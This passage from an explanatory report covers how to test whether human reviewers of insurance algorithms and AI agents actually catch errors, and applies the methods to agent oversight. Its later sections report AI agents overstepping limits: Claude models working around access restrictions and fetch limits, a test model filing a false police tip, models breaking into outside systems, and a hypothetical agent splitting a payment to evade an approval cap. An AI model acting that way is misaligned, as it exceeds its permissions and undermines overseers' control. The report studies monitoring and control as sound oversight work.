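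*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while preserving its appearance. It recommends looking at the quality of overrides, whose number alone reveals little, as well as how often staff escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

### Why the override rate alone fails

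An override rate combines three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

override rate = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The override rate counts both useful corrections and new mistakes, so very different reviewers can have the same rate. In an invented example, three teams each review 1,000 recommendations and override 2% of them.

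| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong (*e*) | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of wrong outputs corrected (*d*) | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of right outputs wrongly changed (*f*) | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 180 | 220 |

Team A makes no mistakes, team B misses nine errors in ten, and team C makes the results worse. A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell the teams apart.

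A high override rate is not reassuring either, because reviewers may be changing correct outputs. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e·d* is larger than (1 − *e*)·*f*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. Suppose 2% of an algorithm's outputs are wrong and reviewers correct three-quarters of those. Review still adds more errors than it removes if reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.5% of the right outputs, because there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a regulator might reasonably accept several mistaken approvals to prevent one mistaken refusal.

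The override rate is more useful when someone has measured the machine's error rate, *e*, separately, because reviewers must override an output to correct it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the two rates, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That conclusion is too harsh when the operator has seen few cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors.

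### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure *d* is to give reviewers files with errors the tester knows about. A quality team, separate from the underwriters, could take old applications, change the names and add one mistake to each, such as a court record with the wrong date of birth. It would put these files into the normal queue over several months and withdraw each one before the insurer sent a letter or issued a policy.

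Suppose the team plants 60 such files and the underwriters correct 45. Their catch rate is 75%, but another 60 files might have given a somewhat different result. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 63% to 84%. With 240 files and the same catch rate, it would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

The team should also plant files in which the recommendation is right, to measure *f*. If underwriters wrongly change 3 of 60, the rate is 5%, with a range of about 2% to 14%. Researchers who study airport baggage screening sort decisions in the same way. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies signal detection theory to screeners, who can find a threat, miss it, raise a false alarm or correctly pass a harmless bag.

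The refused applicant's underwriter would catch almost none of the mismatched birth dates, however attentive she was, because her screen does not show them. The test measures the whole review process, including the information and time the insurer gives its staff. A poor result is a reason to check the screen and the workload before blaming the underwriter.

Airports have used this method for years. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots one of these pictures learns immediately that it was a test.

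People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting errors may also help reviewers find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on them. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. So if an insurer plants only false court records, its underwriters may get better at checking court records but not at noticing a wrong diagnosis.

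This creates a trade-off between measuring reviewers and improving them. If planted errors make up a sixth of the queue, the same share as planted targets in the students' displays, reviewers may become unusually alert, and the result will make the insurer's review look better than it normally is. Sixty planted files among 10,000 would probably change their behaviour very little.

### Deciding the same file twice

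In a blind second review, a second underwriter decides a random sample of refused applications on all the evidence, without seeing the score, the recommendation or the first decision. Unlike a test with planted errors, which shows how reviewers handle invented mistakes, this can reveal mistakes in real decisions.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, does something similar with firearms evidence. Normally a second examiner can see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification, the laboratory hides them. A manager compares the two results, and the examiners then discuss any difference.

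Suppose a second underwriter reads 200 refusals and would have approved 20 of them. The insurer can't assume she is right every time, so a small panel examines those 20 files and decides 12 of the refusals were mistakes. The estimated error rate is therefore 6%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 10%. The true rate may be higher, because both underwriters could have missed the same error.

The insurer can combine this result with its override rate to estimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. Suppose they overrule 20 of 1,000 recommended refusals, correctly each time, and 6% of the remaining 980 are wrong. The software then made about 79 errors, of which the reviewers caught 20, or 25%. If the same reviewers caught 75% of the planted errors, those errors were probably too easy to spot. The insurer also needs to check that the overrides were correct, which it can do by including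 some overruled files in the blind sample.

### Why reversals on appeal mislead

Reversals on appeal are poor evidence of how good the original decisions were when few people appeal, though insurers and their critics often cite them. InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA insurers still reject 1 in 5 claims* reports that insurers denied about 8 million claims in 2024 in the states that use the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of those denials to the insurer, or at most about 16,000. It adds that 56% of the appeals "were upheld", which could mean that either the patient or the insurer won.

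The appeal figures provide almost no information about denials that nobody appealed. Insurers reversed perhaps 7,000 to 9,000 denials, or about 0.1% of the total. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1%, if every unappealed denial was right, to above 99.9%, if every one was wrong. Neither extreme is plausible, but using the appeals to narrow the range requires an assumption about who appeals.

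Two insurers can have identical appeal records even if one wrongly denies 30 times as many claims as the other. In a hypothetical example, each insurer denies 10,000 claims, receives 20 appeals and reverses ten of its decisions. The first wrongly denied 100 patients, ten of whom appealed. The second wrongly denied 3,000 patients, and only ten of them appealed.

A denial can also be reversed when the reviewer made no mistake. InsuranceNewsNet attributes 77% of the denials to paperwork or plan design rather than medical judgment, so a patient may win an appeal by sending a missing document. In Wisconsin, Molina had reversed its decision in 37% of the appeals in the examiners' sample, and the examiners found no pattern in the reasons. Appeals can still help auditors find particular faults, but to estimate how many denials are wrong, auditors need a random sample that includes patients who never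 complained.

### Objections to testing reviewers

Reviewers might recognise planted files and take more care with them. In a 1977 national study, forensic laboratories made errors more often when the samples looked like routine work than when the laboratories knew they were being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may inflate accuracy. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the test images used at airports look unrealistic.

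But careful testers can disguise most planted cases as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston laboratory submitted 973 planted cases from 2015 to 2018. Its analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as planted. A separate quality division invented names and addresses, used genuine police case numbers and copied the usual packaging. For blood tests, it bought samples with known alcohol levels and removed the supplier's labels.

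In insurance, the most careful underwriters are the most likely to discover a planted file, a problem the laboratory mostly avoids. An underwriter who telephones the applicant or orders his medical records will find that he does not exist. The quality team could have someone ready to answer the telephone, or treat the request for records as a pass and withdraw the file. It would also have to keep invented people out of databases that other insurers use. Houston faced a similar problem with fingerprints and limited its planted cases to property and nonviolent crimes, for which the laboratory searches prints only in a local database.

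Staff and insurers may also game the results. If an insurer demanded a 10% override rate, underwriters could meet it by reversing every tenth recommendation without reading the file. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, this would correct 5 errors in every 1,000 files and create 95 new ones. Measuring both *d* and *f* exposes this, because a person who overrules at random changes right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A reviewer who corrects 75% of wrong outputs and changes 5% of right ones can clearly tell them apart. Insurers could still choose easy errors for their own tests, so a regulator or outside auditor should select at least some of the errors and regularly change the types used.

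The objection that underwriters disagree about what is "correct" is stronger. Two competent underwriters may reach different decisions about the same heart condition, and after a refusal the insurer never finds out who was right. Even careful research depends on people's opinions about what is correct. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, measures correctness as agreement with labels assigned by people, and acknowledges that some labels may be wrong.

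Many errors do not depend on judgment, though, such as a court record matched to the wrong applicant or a refusal that departs from the insurer's written guidelines. Planted tests should use errors like these. For disputed cases, the insurer could have three underwriters decide separately and report how often they disagree. If they split on a third of the files, the regulator would learn that the outcome for those applicants depends on who reviews the file. Neither method would detect a bad guideline that everyone follows correctly. Tests of outcomes for different groups are better suited to that.

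Testing costs much less than reviewing every file properly. Suppose an underwriter again costs €60 an hour and needs half an hour per file. Preparing 120 planted files at an hour each would cost €7,200, having underwriters review them would cost €3,600, and a blind second review of 200 files would cost €6,000. The total of €16,800 is about 6% of the €300,000 that a proper review of 10,000 refusals would cost. But a nominal review of those refusals costs only €6,700, so an insurer with a nominal reviewer is unlikely to volunteer for tests that cost about two and a half times as much.

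Insurers already do some auditing of this kind. Molina audits a random sample of the claims it processes and every claim on which it pays $50,000 or more. Auditors could also save money by concentrating on the decisions most likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods that use signals such as the AI's stated confidence to limit the share of errors nobody audits while checking as few decisions as possible. But this measure doesn't include errors that an auditor reviews and misses, so the auditor's own accuracy still needs testing.

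Finally, secret tests are a form of surveillance. Airports use the results against individuals, and Becker and colleagues note that US screeners must retrain if their monthly scores fall below a standard. An insurer would have weaker grounds for doing this, because its samples would be much smaller. If six underwriters share 60 planted files and one catches seven of her ten, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to rank her against her colleagues. The insurer could tell staff that it runs such tests without saying when, and report only team results to managers and regulators. That would give the insurer less reason to punish an underwriter for misses caused by her screen or workload, and underwriters less reason to treat every file as a possible test.

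## What the insurance rules suggest for overseeing AI agents

The tests that would expose a careless underwriter rely on her making one decision per file. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act without human input at each step. It may take dozens of actions on a single claim.

Insurance regulators have begun to ask about AI agents. In version 5.0 of the supplement, the NAIC (2026) added a definition of agentic AI, which likewise describes systems that can keep working towards a goal without a person directing each step. Such an agent might read a file, choose the next action, carry it out through other software, check the result and adjust. Regulators also ask insurers how they assess the autonomy and reversibility of their AI systems.

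The questionnaire's older labels fit AI agents badly because Exhibit C has only one field for whether a model automates, augments or supports decisions. An agent might pay small claims on its own, recommend what to do with large ones and only look up information for others, so no single label would describe it.

### What AM Best told the regulators

Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best discussed AI agents with the NAIC working group in August. According to the NAIC minutes, he sees agents as a new problem because they act instead of only recommending, so one error can trigger others before a person can intervene. In his view, an agent that processes narrowly defined endorsements (changes to an existing policy) needs less governance than one that pays claims. His presentation did not change how AM Best rates insurers.

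His question about whether a reviewer has enough information, time and authority concerned systems that assist a person, such as a tool that summarises claims for an adjuster. For agents, he looks for more concrete evidence:

- The insurer has tested what the agent has permission to do.
- Logs allow the insurer to reconstruct the agent's actions.
- Someone can stop the process and return it to a safe state.
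- A person has the authority to override the agent's actions.

He also said that the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up information differs from changing someone's cover or issuing a payment. For agents too, he wants insurers to have an example of a person stepping in.

Few insurers seem ready to produce such evidence, since he usually hears that a human is in the loop, with little documentation to support it. That answer is even vaguer for an agent than for a score, because it doesn't specify which of the agent's actions the human looks at.

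Imsirovic said that insurers' agentic AI is mostly in pilots, in roles such as answering common questions or helping with research. Elsewhere, agents have gained more power to act. He cited work by the Bank of England and the UK government's AI Security Institute on more than 177,000 tools that developers built for agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

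### A claims agent, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer uses an AI agent to handle water damage claims. A customer claims $9,000 after a pipe bursts, and her plumber's invoice mentions corrosion. The agent reads the file and wrongly classifies the damage as a gradual leak, which her policy covers only up to $2,000. It asks her for maintenance records, which matter for a gradual leak, but not for photographs of the broken pipe. It then sets aside a reserve of $2,000 for the expected cost of the claim, pays her $2,000, and closes the file.

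Suppose the insurer requires a claims handler to approve every payment. She sees an invoice that mentions corrosion, a customer without maintenance records, a policy limit of $2,000, and a matching reserve and payment. She could open every document in the file and find no contradiction, because the agent chose what to collect after making its mistake. In the case of the refused life applicant, there was at least a court record that contradicted the application, although it was not on the underwriter's screen.

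Her screen also describes the decision as a payment, so she may not notice that it is adverse and leaves the customer $7,000 short.

| Step | Can the insurer undo it? | Approval that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the damage | Yes, but later steps soon depend on it | A person, if the classification reduces cover |
| Request documents | Partly, since the customer has already spent time on them | None, if the agent uses permitted letters |
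| Set the reserve | Yes, with a new entry | A person above a set amount |
| Pay the claim | Only if the customer returns the money | A person above a set amount |
| Pay less than the customer claimed | Yes, but she may never object | A person, before the letter goes out |

The table shows a conflict in setting approval requirements action by action. Paying is the hardest step for the insurer to reverse, so it has good reason to have its handlers approve payments. But the customer needs protection from underpayment, which the insurer could easily correct if anyone noticed. Approval rules based only on reversibility would protect the insurer's money better than the customer's claim.

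It is also unclear which step is "the decision". Under SCHUFA, the CJEU's ruling on credit scores, an earlier automated step can itself be a decision if the final outcome draws strongly on it. The agent's classification determined everything that followed, so a European court could plausibly treat it as a decision, even if a handler had carefully approved the payment. An agent may take several such steps in one file, and the insurer would have to identify them in advance.

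The agent may take too many actions for handlers to approve each one. If it handles 200 claims a day and takes 30 actions on each, spending 40 seconds on every action would take handlers about 67 hours a day in total. Small error rates also add up. If each action is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about 26% of claims contain at least one mistake. A handler who checks only single actions could therefore underestimate how many customers are affected.

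Other errors are too small to catch in any one file. If an agent set every reserve $500 too low, no handler would question the difference, but over 50,000 claims the insurer would understate its reserves by $25 million.

Some of an AI agent's actions may not belong to any claim file. At the August meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot misleading a customer, a mistake staff can correct, with an agent permanently deleting the company's claims data to free storage space. Human review of claims would not prevent the deletion, so the insurer would have to deny the agent permission to delete the data.

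### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

No insurer appears to have published figures on how well people supervise its AI agents, so the best evidence comes from software development. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Like the underwriter's 99 confirmations in 100, the 97% figure proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe.

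Anthropic ran a planted-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

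Anthropic was using these results to justify making an automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. A trained claims handler with a manageable queue might well do better. But the decline over a session should concern any insurer that plans to show its handlers hundreds of requests a day.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may reject many because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. An insurer could still have its agent present a plan before working on a claim. If the agent planned to treat the damage as a gradual leak, request maintenance records and pay at most $2,000, the handler would be shown the mistaken classification before the agent had built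 a file around it.

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they examine each result. This kind of oversight depends on someone watching closely enough to know when to interrupt, which is easier for a programmer following one task than for a claims handler responsible for 200 cases.

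### Making sure someone can stop the agent

The authority to stop a system carries over from the insurance rules to AI agents more easily than most other requirements, but stopping an agent takes more than overruling a score. An underwriter can overrule a score by ignoring it. If a handler stops an agent halfway through a claim, the agent may already have sent the customer a letter asking for records or entered a reserve in the accounts, so the insurer also needs a way to find and reverse the completed steps.

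An insurer that stops an agent also needs people to do its work in the meantime. Mary Block of Vermont told the working group that she would plan for shutting down an agent as she would for the disappearance of a key employee. If a person takes half an hour per claim, an insurer with 200 claims a day needs about 13 handlers working eight hours each. If it kept only four when it introduced the agent, stopping the agent would leave about 136 more claims unhandled every day, and managers would be reluctant to do it. The supplement's question about staff cuts therefore also bears on whether an insurer could stop its agent in practice.

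Limits on an AI agent work only if the agent does not get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did so. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

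A claims agent with similar habits might get around a $5,000 limit on unapproved payments by splitting an $8,000 payment in two. Nobody has reported an insurer's agent doing this, but a sensible limit would apply to the total paid on a claim and be enforced by the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

Developers can also try to build agents that accept limits. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models would require them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), from the magazine THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. An insurer would still need its own controls, because such a code describes how the developer wants the model to behave, and the insurer would have to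 test whether it does.

### Naming who is responsible

Insurance rules often make a particular person responsible. In Colorado, a clinician must be "ultimately responsible" for certain denials of care, and an officer signs the insurer's annual report. An experiment with teams of AI agents suggests that naming a responsible party can help, but that the benefit does not come from the naming alone.

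In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both their safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and their cost goal, so they had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight others. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and small with two more.

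The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data and less likely to fix problems outside their own part. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it, most of the difference between teams and single agents disappeared.

Several remedies that resemble insurance practice did not reliably help:

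- agents reviewing one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety
- requiring agents to escalate concerns to the project manager

Having the project manager choose one agent as safety lead worked better, though results varied across models. The most reliable arrangement combined that lead with a written safety specification for the whole team. Averaged across models, teams with both caught a share of sepsis cases about 32 percentage points higher than an ordinary team did.

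The safety lead could change any part of the system and had to make sure the finished version was safe. Colorado's clinician is responsible but has no stated duty to check anything, so her position only partly resembles the lead's. Escalation also failed, which matters because many insurers plan to have software refer doubtful cases to a person. In the water-damage claim, the agent would not have referred anything, because it did not treat its classification as doubtful.

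The lead was itself an AI agent, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's models, so the experiment does not show that a named manager at an insurer would have the same effect. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. Still, the result supports requiring the insurer to name a person who tests complete claims, from the first document to the final letter, and can change any step.

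### Testing outcomes and planting errors

Testing outcomes suits agents well because it doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took. An insurer could check whether the agent pays less than customers claimed more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, or how its reserves compare with final costs. The second test would reveal the $500 error that no handler would notice. As in Colorado, such tests miss individual mistakes, and they may also go out of date faster. Imsirovic pointed out that an insurer can keep the same model and materially change the risk by giving it more time, better tools or wider permissions. Last quarter's results may then not reflect how the agent works now.

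Planted errors can also be used to test the oversight of AI agents, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows. An insurer could plant a claim with a misleading invoice to see whether the agent misclassifies it and, if so, whether the handler notices. But a test file is harder to contain when an agent acts on it than when it sits in an underwriter's queue, because the agent might write to a real plumber, order a report from an outside company or pay someone.

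The false police tip shows how a test of an AI agent can have effects outside the test. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the site had marked it as spam and not forwarded it.

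That was 81 days later, enough time for a claims agent handling 200 claims a day to finish about 16,000. The spam marking limited the harm, but Anthropic's own oversight did not find the tip soon enough to matter. An insurer with complete logs could have the same delay, because logs help only when someone searches them.

### Reading each file and understanding the output

The duty to read each file is hard to apply to agents if it means following everything the agent did, but it remains workable for adverse decisions. If the claims agent proposes to pay less than the customer asked in 20 of its 200 daily claims, handlers can spend ten minutes on each of those 20 and finish in three hours and 20 minutes. California's SB 1120 already requires something close to this in health care, where software may help approve requests but a clinician has to decide denials on medical grounds.

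The insurer would have to define an adverse decision by its effect on the customer, so that a $2,000 payment on a $9,000 claim goes to a handler even though the agent recorded it as a payment. The handler also needs the customer's original claim and a chance to talk to her, as well as the file the agent assembled.

The requirement to understand the system's output is harder to meet. In its draft guidance, the UK's ICO expects reviewers to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. That is reasonable for a score built from a few factors. But an agent may leave a long record of searches, messages and intermediate results, and a claims handler could read all of it without learning why the agent gave so much weight to a word such as "corrosion". She could ask the agent, but its explanation may also be wrong.

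The claims handler doesn't need to understand the agent to check whether the pipe burst suddenly. The plumber could probably tell her in a two-minute call. Regulators could therefore focus less on whether reviewers understand the system and more on whether they have independent evidence of the few facts that decide a claim. This works as long as a claims handler can judge those facts. It would offer less protection where the agent is more capable in the subject than any of its reviewers, because they might not recognise which facts were decisive.

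### Whether AI should help people review

If agents produce more than people can read, other AI systems could read it first. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. In one incident inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check blocked the attempt.

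The company found a similar difference in real use, among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

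The other argument concerns the volume of material to review. After discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. At 40 seconds per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 102,000 hours, or a year's work for 64 people.

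Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, which relied on an AI agent to save time, overlooked a set of transcripts, including one that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A later, larger search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to establish a high catch rate, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 51% to 100%.

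AI reviewers may also share the weaknesses of the systems they check. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reviewer agents running on the same model as the agents they checked did not reliably make teams safer. An AI reviewer's verdict can mislead the person who reads it, as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists reading mammograms. The Colorado attorney general's August draft of the state's AI rules would bar automated decision systems from assisting a human reviewer on appeal.

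A complete ban would be hard to justify for agents, given how few dangerous commands people caught unaided. But under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, if one AI denies an insurance claim and another confirms the denial, the decision is still solely automated, no matter how accurate the second AI is. Apart from accuracy, one reason to require a person is that a customer can give them facts that neither system had and hold someone responsible for the answer.

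An insurer could use AI to choose which additional files a handler reads and to point her to conflicting evidence, while she decides every reduction and denial herself. The insurer should not assume that the handler and the AI together catch much more than the AI alone. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. The testers had little information beyond the text of the command, so a claims handler would probably need a different source of information, such as the plumber, to do much better.
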